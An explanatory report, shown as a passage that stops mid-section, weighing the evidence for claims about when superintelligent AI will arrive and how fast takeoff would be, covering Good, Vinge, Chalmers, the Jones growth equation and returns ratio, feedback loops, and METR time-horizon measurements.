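# How Well the Evidence Supports Claims About When Superintelligent AI Will Arrive and How Fast the Transition Would Be

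## What is claimed, and what could support it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and researchers, economists and company executives disagree about when somebody will and whether the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence would take months or decades. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and called the expected outcome "the Singularity".

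For most of the time since then, the debate had very little data, but it now has some. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists among the evidence a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician found with Anthropic's model Claude, and a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models have been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate. Such evidence is relevant to some claims about superintelligence but barely relevant to others, so it helps to distinguish the claims.

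### Four separate claims

People who expect superintelligence soon usually hold a package of views. Williams divides it into imminent self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation of the world, and points out that each part combines a direction with a speed. If dates get a heading of their own, there are four claims:

- AI will reach a stated level of ability by a stated date.
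- AI that does AI research will make progress accelerate.
- The result will be AI that is expert at everything, and not only at AI research.
- The world outside the laboratories will then change quickly.

A person can accept any one of these and reject the next.

A predicted date for advanced AI means little unless the level of AI is defined. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, mentions a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date for human-level AI of either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The group instead uses a series of defined levels. An Automated Coder is AI for which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do all of a company's AI research by itself, which makes the human researchers obsolete.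 Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or exceeds the leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work, and superintelligence is more capable still. Defining the levels can make a forecast specific enough to revise. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, the lead author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, so a slowdown imposed by governments would make the date wrong without refuting the forecast.

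Even if a company automates its research on schedule, progress might not accelerate. More research effort brings more discoveries, but each discovery leaves harder ones to make. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues' *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) applies a standard model of innovation to algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra research effort speeds progress, and β measures how fast further progress gets harder. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and effective research effort grows in proportion to A, then the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β).

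Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on the returns ratio, λ/β. With λ at 0.8 and β at 1, each doubling of efficiency takes about 15 percent longer than the one before, so progress gradually slows even in a laboratory with no human researchers. With λ at 1.2 and β still at 1, each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the last. In this model, an explosion follows only if the ratio is above 1, whereas Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

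Acceleration could also stay narrow. To keep the loop going, AI has to be good at finding better algorithms, a task where success can be checked quickly and easily. Success is harder to check in law, management and laboratory biology, and skill in these fields may depend on data that better algorithms cannot supply. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating the capabilities that feed back into AI research from those that drive the wider economy, and they show that the first kind can accelerate while the second does not. They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. The world would then have a SAR but no TED-AI, and the signs would be solutions to old problems in mathematics alongside slow progress in messier fields.

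Even AI that is expert at everything would have to be deployed before it could change the economy. Firms reorganise slowly, regulators may object, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. The AI of those years was far short of TED-AI, so the survey is weak evidence about what TED-AI would do, but it does establish that economic output can lag behind AI's abilities for a while. "Quickly" also has to be defined with a number. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects many usages, including that of one influential report, in which "explosive growth" begins when world output grows by more than 30 percent a year.

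### Recursive self-improvement and the singularity

The term "recursive self-improvement" causes confusion because people use it to mean different things. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR distinguish three meanings in a note about *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper they co-wrote. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, among others, apply the term to any feedback from what models can do to how models improve. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for full autonomy, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor.

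Feedback, autonomy and acceleration do not always occur together. Programmers who use a compiler to write a better compiler already have feedback, and Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, remarks in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint. The fully automated laboratory with λ at 0.8 has autonomy but no acceleration. Progress could also accelerate while humans still choose the problems. Cunningham quotes Clark distinguishing a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI compounds the productivity of the laboratories. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" conflate fundamentally different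 ambitions.

Whitfill and Cunningham dropped the term "recursive self-improvement" from their technical work. They ask instead whether feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. In this report, "recursive self-improvement" has its weakest sense, which is feedback from what AI systems can do to how fast better ones appear, whether or not humans take part. An "intelligence explosion" here is a period in which that feedback makes capability grow at an accelerating rate. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for capability that goes to infinity in finite time.

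Mathematicians call growth that reaches infinity in a finite time a singularity, and the example with λ at 1.2 contains one. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 13 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a little under eight years. Readers need not take the infinity literally. David Roodman, whose equation for the history of world output has the same property, wrote of the explosion it points to that "It wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big." In popular use, "the singularity" instead means a point beyond which people cannot foresee the future.

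In the summer of 2026, Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both used "singularity" in its popular sense. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on July 22, and three days later Altman told a podcast "We are now, like, in the singularity." Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, observes that Altman's remark was a claim about a word rather than about a new capability. Reporters gave the word different meanings. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took it to mean that AI can improve itself, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, took it to mean that AI surpasses humans. In a follow-up quoted in The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 1, 2026* (2026), Musk said that AI is "already superhuman at many things", a standard that pocket calculators met for arithmetic fifty years ago.

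If any feedback counts, Musk and Altman were right, but they would also have been right years earlier. If only full autonomy counts, Altman's June 2025 essay undercuts the claim, because it described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and said that this was different from an AI system rewriting its own code autonomously. No observation can count against the statement until the speaker picks a meaning. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports the same complaint from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, that none of the executives had defined the term. The economist William Nordhaus did give a testable definition of the singularity, as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, and world output in 2026 was growing nowhere near that fast.

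A feeling that the present moment is special does not support these claims either. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve, the path looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind.

### Five kinds of support

The support offered for these claims consists of narratives, extrapolated trends, mathematical models, theorems or physical bounds, and measurements. Several quantities appear in more than one of these types of support.

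| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Effective compute | Physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it |
| Experiment compute | Computing power for testing research ideas, as distinct from training the final model |
| Time horizon | The length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time |
| Uplift | How many times faster or more productive people are with AI than without it |
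| Capability index | A single score combining many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Pretraining loss | How badly a base model predicts unseen text; perplexity is the same measure on another scale |
| Generation time | The time one AI system takes to produce its improved successor |
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | How easily one input to research, such as thinking, can replace another, such as experiment compute |

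**Narratives.** *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, tells a detailed story of how superintelligence might arrive. Writing such a story can show that a sequence of events is coherent, and may expose a missing step, but it cannot show that the sequence is likely. A story of ten events, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, comes true in full about one time in nine. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland grants that vague statements are more likely to be true but defends detail as a way of getting specific hypotheses, which people can later check. By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project put real progress at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, while conceding that a predicted consolidation of China's AI projects had apparently not happened. That gives some support for the scenario's pace up to 2026, but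 it doesn't test the later part of the story, in which superintelligence arrives.

Predicting an event by extrapolating a trend requires a reason to think the trend's causes will persist and a point on the trend line that corresponds to the event. Both can be missing. The AI Futures Project extrapolated AI companies' revenue, then about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually, and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gives the exercise some weight but admits there is something silly about it, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off. Time horizons have a steadier record, having doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and faster since 2024. But the AI Futures Project acknowledges that it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

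Building a mathematical model requires stating assumptions, so readers can see which ones the answer depends on. Even if the derivation is correct, the conclusion is only as reliable as the numbers put into it. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, for example, progress accelerates by itself if three quantities multiply to more than 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. They put the return to research at 1 and the response of capability at 6.5, so to reach that threshold, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research effort by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift after a rise of about 16 points, which comes to 9 percent a point, so on these figures AI progress is not yet self-sustaining.

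The return of 1, however, assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year while research effort also triples. The same paper lists a 2026 estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which covers all of model development rather than pretraining alone. With that estimate, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, and the reported 9 percent exceeds it. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but it doesn't show that an explosion has begun, because the economists think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate and call the whole calibration very rough.

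Forecasts of speed are just as sensitive to their assumptions. In the AI Futures Project's model, the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence rose from 1 year to 1.75 years when Lifland substituted his own lower estimate of how fast AI improves at choosing and interpreting experiments for Kokotajlo's. The group describes many of its model's parameters as intuitive guesses.

**Theorems and physical bounds** can rule things out for good, provided the real system meets their premises. For example, if a kernel (the low-level program that runs a chip's arithmetic) already achieves 50 percent of the possible efficiency, no researcher, human or artificial, can improve it more than twofold. But engineers could reach that limit next month or in 2040. Predicting the date also requires estimates of how much progress remains and how fast it will happen. A limit may not even restrict the speed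 much. A ceiling a million times above human ability would rule out infinite ability but still allow an intelligence explosion.

**Measurements.** Only measurement can establish what has already happened, but researchers can usually measure only something close to the quantity they want. In measuring uplift, for example, a fourfold speed-up on engineering tasks, even if real, means less than a fourfold speed-up of research, because research also requires compute for experiments. Using a measurement to forecast 2030 also requires a trend or a model, with the weaknesses of either. Some of the most useful figures are not public. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of research spending AI companies devote to running AI for their own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding's share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months, but without a starting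 level, the share itself can't be calculated.

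## The case that self-improving AI would produce an intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that people would never need to invent anything again.

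Most of Good's argument follows from his definition. A machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task also beats everyone at designing machines, so if it was the best machine people could design, it can design a better one. The definition doesn't specify how much better, and Good's passage gives no reason to expect the improvements to stay large from one machine to the next.

Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Good got the date wrong despite correctly expecting the design to involve vast artificial neural circuitry. The leading AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks.

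### Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, adopted Good's idea of a runaway process and estimated when it would start. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Predicting a date from that trend requires knowing how much computing power a mind needs, and Vinge reported little agreement about that. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought hardware as powerful as a human brain was ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If so, the computers of the time might have been ten orders of magnitude short. Vinge also expected the software to be tricky and to arrive later than the hardware.

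Vinge argued for speed by analogy. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection does, whereas humans can model the world in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would outpace humans as humans outpace animals. The analogy makes a large jump easier to imagine but doesn't show how fast it would happen, and Vinge didn't claim that it did. He also wrote that if he was wrong, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

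The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* forecast human-level AI by 2030. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traced that forecast to estimates of when engineers could emulate an entire human brain, which he thought most neuroscientists would find overoptimistic. The leading systems of 2026 do not emulate a brain, so even if human-level AI arrives by 2030, Kurzweil's reason for expecting it by then will have been largely wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the intelligence explosion, extrapolated hardware trends in 1996 to predict a singularity by 2021, and later disowned both the estimate and the method.

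These dates come from trends in chips or brain science, not from Good's argument. Whether they prove right or wrong is therefore little evidence of whether self-improving AI, once it existed, would produce an intelligence explosion.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "singularity" for the intelligence explosion itself, whether or not anything goes to infinity, and divides the case for it into three premises:

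- There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
- If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- If there is, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Each premise assumes there are no "defeaters", meaning disasters, shortages of resources, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. Human-level AI comes "before long", which Chalmers defines as within centuries, and each later step comes "soon after", which means within decades. The argument therefore implies only that, without defeaters, superintelligence will arrive within the next few centuries. Chalmers himself would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040. Acceleration alone also does not amount to a break in human history, which *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, treats as a separate component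 of the claim.

Chalmers gives two arguments that people can build human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people can in principle emulate any machine. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The step from there to AI above the human level depends on what he calls extendible methods, which people can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is hard to extend, because improving the process does not make the children more intelligent. If machine learning produced human-level AI, people could extend it by improving the learning algorithm or running it for longer.

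The last premise is the intelligence explosion itself, which Chalmers frames as a mathematical induction. If the first machine above human level can create a successor that is smarter by at least a fixed step, and every later machine can do the same, the series eventually passes any level of intelligence. The induction is valid, but it depends on a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument, and says that denying it is perhaps the most promising way to resist the conclusion.

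His own numbers show how much depends on it. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the successor designs one 5 percent more intelligent, the next gain is 2.5 percent, and the gains keep halving forever. Every machine is more intelligent than its maker, as Good said it would be, but none is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first.

Chalmers defends proportionality by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. The difference in their design ability is fairly small, he argues, but it made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because it is a single comparison picked for its famous result, and the thesis has to hold across many generations of machines unlike any person. Chalmers also grants that whether the thesis holds depends on how intelligence is measured, since growth that is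 proportional on one scale may not be on another, such as a logarithmic one. His partial solution is to substitute any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, as long as increasing it also increases the other abilities people care about. The argument then depends on how strongly these abilities correlate, which Chalmers calls an open question.

A journal later published a symposium on the paper. Chalmers answered 26 contributions in *The Singularity: A Reply* and was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on the proportionality thesis. Economists have since given the thesis more attention under another name.

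### The growth equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how a stock of ideas grows. In the notation of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), it reads:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is its yearly increase, L is research effort and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles what they get done. The exponent β is above 0 because people find the easy ideas first. If the number of researchers stays fixed, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls as A rises. Jones attributed the steady growth of modern economies to steady population growth.

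Now let AI do the research. Economists who apply the equation to AI take A to be the efficiency of software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. Effort is then computing power C multiplied by efficiency, L = C · A, and putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, if C is fixed, A grows at a rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so its percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β).

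When A doubles, research effort also doubles, which multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides the speed by 2^β. The two effects cancel at the threshold, λ/β = 1, where growth is exponential.

Yudkowsky's 1996 argument is a special case. It assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time. If the designers are AI systems that run on the chips they design, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months, so speed passes every finite level within four years. The argument reaches this conclusion by leaving out diminishing returns, which in Jones's terms means setting λ to 1 and β to 0.

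With less extreme values, the outcome depends on small differences. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes one year. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it, which gives these results:

| Exponent 1+λ−β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
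| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 3.5 years | 20 years | 101 years |

The top row could come from λ at 1 and β at 0.8, and the bottom row from those two values swapped. After two years an observer would struggle to tell the rows apart, because their second doublings are less than four months apart, but by the twentieth doubling the gap is more than ninety years. A small difference in an uncertain parameter therefore decides the outcome, and early progress gives little indication of which row applies.

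Jones chose a power of A for convenience, but the choice affects whether A can reach infinity at a finite date. If A instead grew at a rate proportional to A · log A, each doubling would still be quicker than the last, but A would never reach infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses this case to distinguish accelerating growth from growth with a mathematical singularity, and adds that a singularity also requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

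### Estimates of the returns ratio

Researchers can estimate λ/β without knowing λ or β separately. While humans do the research and companies increase their effort at a constant growth rate, efficiency eventually grows at a constant rate too, with the added effort just offsetting the growing difficulty. The ratio λ/β then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort.

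*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, takes this approach. For language models, they start with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023. They also use an informal estimate that the cost of running models of equal performance has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, though this partly reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They settle on a doubling time between the two, about 6 months. They conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster than the number of researchers in the field, which puts the ratio above 1.

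That conclusion is fragile. Epoch AI's 95 percent confidence interval for the training figure runs from 5 to 14 months. If research effort doubled every 8 months, that interval alone would allow any ratio from about 0.6 to 1.6. Counting researchers also leaves out the growth in experiment compute. If some of the progress came from running more experiments, headcount understates the growth in research effort and the ratio is too high. Research on language models may also yield unusually large efficiency gains. An analysis of algorithms in general, which Eth and Davidson also cite, found that close to half of the types it covered had become hardly any more efficient over several decades.

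The published ranges are correspondingly wide. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that Epoch AI's estimates for several areas of AI run from 0.8 to 3.5. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden adjust the evidence to account for shortages of experiment compute and for AI that becomes smarter as well as cheaper. Their median is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they acknowledge that guesswork influenced their results.

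Davidson and Houlden also say that progress would "probably (~60%)" accelerate once AI had taken over the research. This figure is not additional evidence, because it follows from their range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the ratio. They spread their probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58 percent of it above 1, where progress would accelerate. A range of 0.3 to 2.7 would give 45 percent by the same method.

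Such a range settles little about how fast software would improve. If λ is 1 and the first doubling again takes a year, ten doublings take two and a half years at a ratio of 3.6 and almost 18,000 years at 0.4. At the lower ratio, software progress on a fixed stock of chips has in effect stopped.

A ratio below 1 is still compatible with a burst of fast progress. The ratio determines whether progress speeds up after AI takes over the research, but the switch to AI researchers may itself bring a jump. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think at 30 times human speed. They guess that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Suppose that efficiency had been doubling every six months, that the jump is eightfold, and that λ is 0.8 and β is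 1. Progress would then slow from the first day, but it would take fifteen doublings to fall back to the old pace. They would take about three years, compared with seven and a half at the old pace. This would not be an explosion as this report uses the word, but the distinction might not matter to people living through it.

Davidson and Houlden combine the jump, the ratio and an assumed ceiling on software to estimate how much AI progress could fit into one year. They find about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of overall progress at recent rates, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It may be more useful as support for a middle position between people who expect the loop to stall and people who expect superintelligence within days than as a source of precise probabilities.

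### Three feedback loops

All of this holds the number of chips fixed, and AI could also help to supply more of them. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops:

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Odds that the loop alone sustains acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip design | Designs better chips and chip-making technology | Many months to refit factories and print new chips | About 65% |
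| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories with robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

The odds are rough judgements that set aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, and the evidence behind them differs from row to row. For chip design, the historical record is fairly encouraging: each doubling of all hardware research inputs produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. The figure would be lower if only the thinking doubled, and not the laboratories and equipment, but it would have to drop a lot to reach 1.

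The case for chip production relies more on simple arithmetic. If robots can build robots and factories, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build. That already gives exponential growth, and any improvement in the robots' design would make growth faster than exponential, unless raw materials ran short. The weak point is the assumption that robots can do all the physical work, from mining to running a factory, since robotics has been one of the slower parts of AI to advance.

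The loops also reinforce one another. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, software alone cannot sustain a steady exponential rate of progress. But if each doubling of software efficiency also led to 19 percent more computing power, research effort would rise by a factor of about 2.4 instead of 2, which would be just enough to sustain that rate. A larger increase in computing power would make progress accelerate. For this reason, Forethought gives software and chip design together about a 75 percent chance of sustaining acceleration, and all three loops together about 90 percent.

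An intelligence explosion could therefore still happen even if the software loop fizzles out. But the loops more likely to produce one are also slower. Forethought describes a scenario in which an explosion requires all three loops together, and progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 before becoming extremely fast. The evidence is thus stronger for an explosion of some kind than for a sudden one, and the 90 percent figure does not support a leap within months.

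*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy, including the connections between research fields. The model includes a technological feedback loop, in which advances in one research sector help the others, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of these loops overcomes diminishing returns. This extends the λ/β condition to many sectors and to research funding. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation of other sectors produce a mathematical singularity within six years.

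That result is stronger than the software equation alone would suggest, because a ratio below 1 in one sector no longer rules out an intelligence explosion. But the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so its six years are not a forecast counted from today. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough, but sceptics dispute, among other things, how fast it will advance.

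### What the equation adds to Good's argument

Whether machines that "could design even better machines" would produce an "explosion" depends on the returns ratio in the equation, which researchers can try to measure but can't settle by definition. Chalmers could defend proportionality only by comparing Turing with an average person, whereas Eth and Davidson could use data on how fast efficiency had grown and how many people had worked on it. Their answer is uncertain, but better data could improve it.

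The equation is narrower, though, because its A measures only efficiency. When A doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but they are no more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI could also put some of its effort into becoming more intelligent, and presumably would where that was more effective.

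More labour is not the same as more intelligence, however. In 1993 Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would produce any human insight. To connect labour with intelligence, Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI's capabilities by as much as it has in recent years. They cite a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might bring a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and each significantly more capable. Good's argument was about the gain in capability, but the growth equation has no term for it.

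## The case that superintelligence will arrive within a few years

The growth equation describes what could happen once AI takes over AI research, but it doesn't give a date for that. In November, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a SAR will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately and substantially slows development. It gives TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

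Their case starts with software, where the tasks that AI can complete have been getting longer at a fairly steady exponential rate for years. If that continues, AI will eventually be able to do all of an AI company's coding. It should also get better at deciding which experiments to run, and each improvement should make the next one come sooner. The group thinks evidence from inside Anthropic shows that this feedback is already strong. Some people outside the group hold similar views. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as writing that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". According to the same article, most people in the AI safety community still think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

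### How METR measures time horizons

AI systems outgrow most benchmarks within a few years, so no single test covers both the models of 2019 and those of 2026. METR combines tests of very different difficulty and uses human working time as the common scale. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, the original set ran from 66 small steps in software work, which take people 1 to 30 seconds, to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR times skilled people on the tasks, has an AI model attempt the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

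p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes people, p is the model's chance of completing it, and k measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. A model with a time horizon of five hours may still fail at many shorter tasks. If k is 1, it completes tasks that take people an hour and a quarter only 80 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success but only 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to figures in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

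Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models had time horizons of up to about 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The exact length is the less certain of those two numbers, because METR has few long tasks and even fewer human times for them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the set of 228 tasks released in January 2026. METR estimated that 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those. Measurements of the strongest models were therefore imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

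The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

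The choice of starting year matters more. In the January data, horizons doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Some of that apparent acceleration may come from measuring difficulty by how long tasks take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's revised figures put GPT-4, from 2023, at about four minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, at an hour. Models therefore passed through the easier range in the years when the trend seemed to steepen. But this can't explain the growth in 2026, when horizons were already far above 30 minutes.

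The acceleration could also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post responding to *Time Horizon 1.1*, attributes part of the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small share of total spending, but the post predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once that share is large. November's figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is slower than the trend from 2024 but faster than the trend from 2023, and METR measured it on different tasks, so it doesn't settle whether the slowdown has started.

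### Benchmark tasks and real research

METR needs tasks with clear answers so that it can score attempts automatically. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this makes the benchmark nearly useless for predicting the automation of real jobs. The tasks seldom involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes that are hard to undo, and METR's human testers were a small, biased sample. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* documents a clear speed-up since 2024 but likewise warns that it may not extend to work that is hard to check.

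For its November update, METR added some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

Data from inside AI companies allow a more direct comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own:

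| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting the same kind of curve as METR to the October column gives a time horizon of a little over two hours, about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. The rate of improvement is much closer to METR's. From March to October, the time horizon doubled between 1.5 and 2.3 times, or once every three to five months, depending on which month's slope is used. These estimates are rough because there are only four data points. The averages also combine very different success rates, such as 79 percent on tasks in monitoring training runs and 25 percent on tasks in writing code to serve models.

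Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, interprets the company data more pessimistically. At 80 percent success, Naam puts the time horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in a particular field may finish a task up to ten times faster. That difference could account for most of the twelvefold gap at 50 percent success but not for the gap at 80 percent. The remaining gap would delay automation by a year or two if it stayed constant, but if it is widening, as Naam argues, METR's trend is a poor guide to when AI will automate research.

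### From a time horizon to a date

Suppose that AI could automate coding once its time horizon reached one working year, or 2,000 hours. Starting from 27 hours, that would take 6.2 more doublings. At METR's latest rate they would take about 22 months, until the autumn of 2028. At the seven-month rate of 2019–2025 they would take about 43 months, until the middle of 2030. But no theory identifies a working year as the right length, and other choices give different waits from November 2026:

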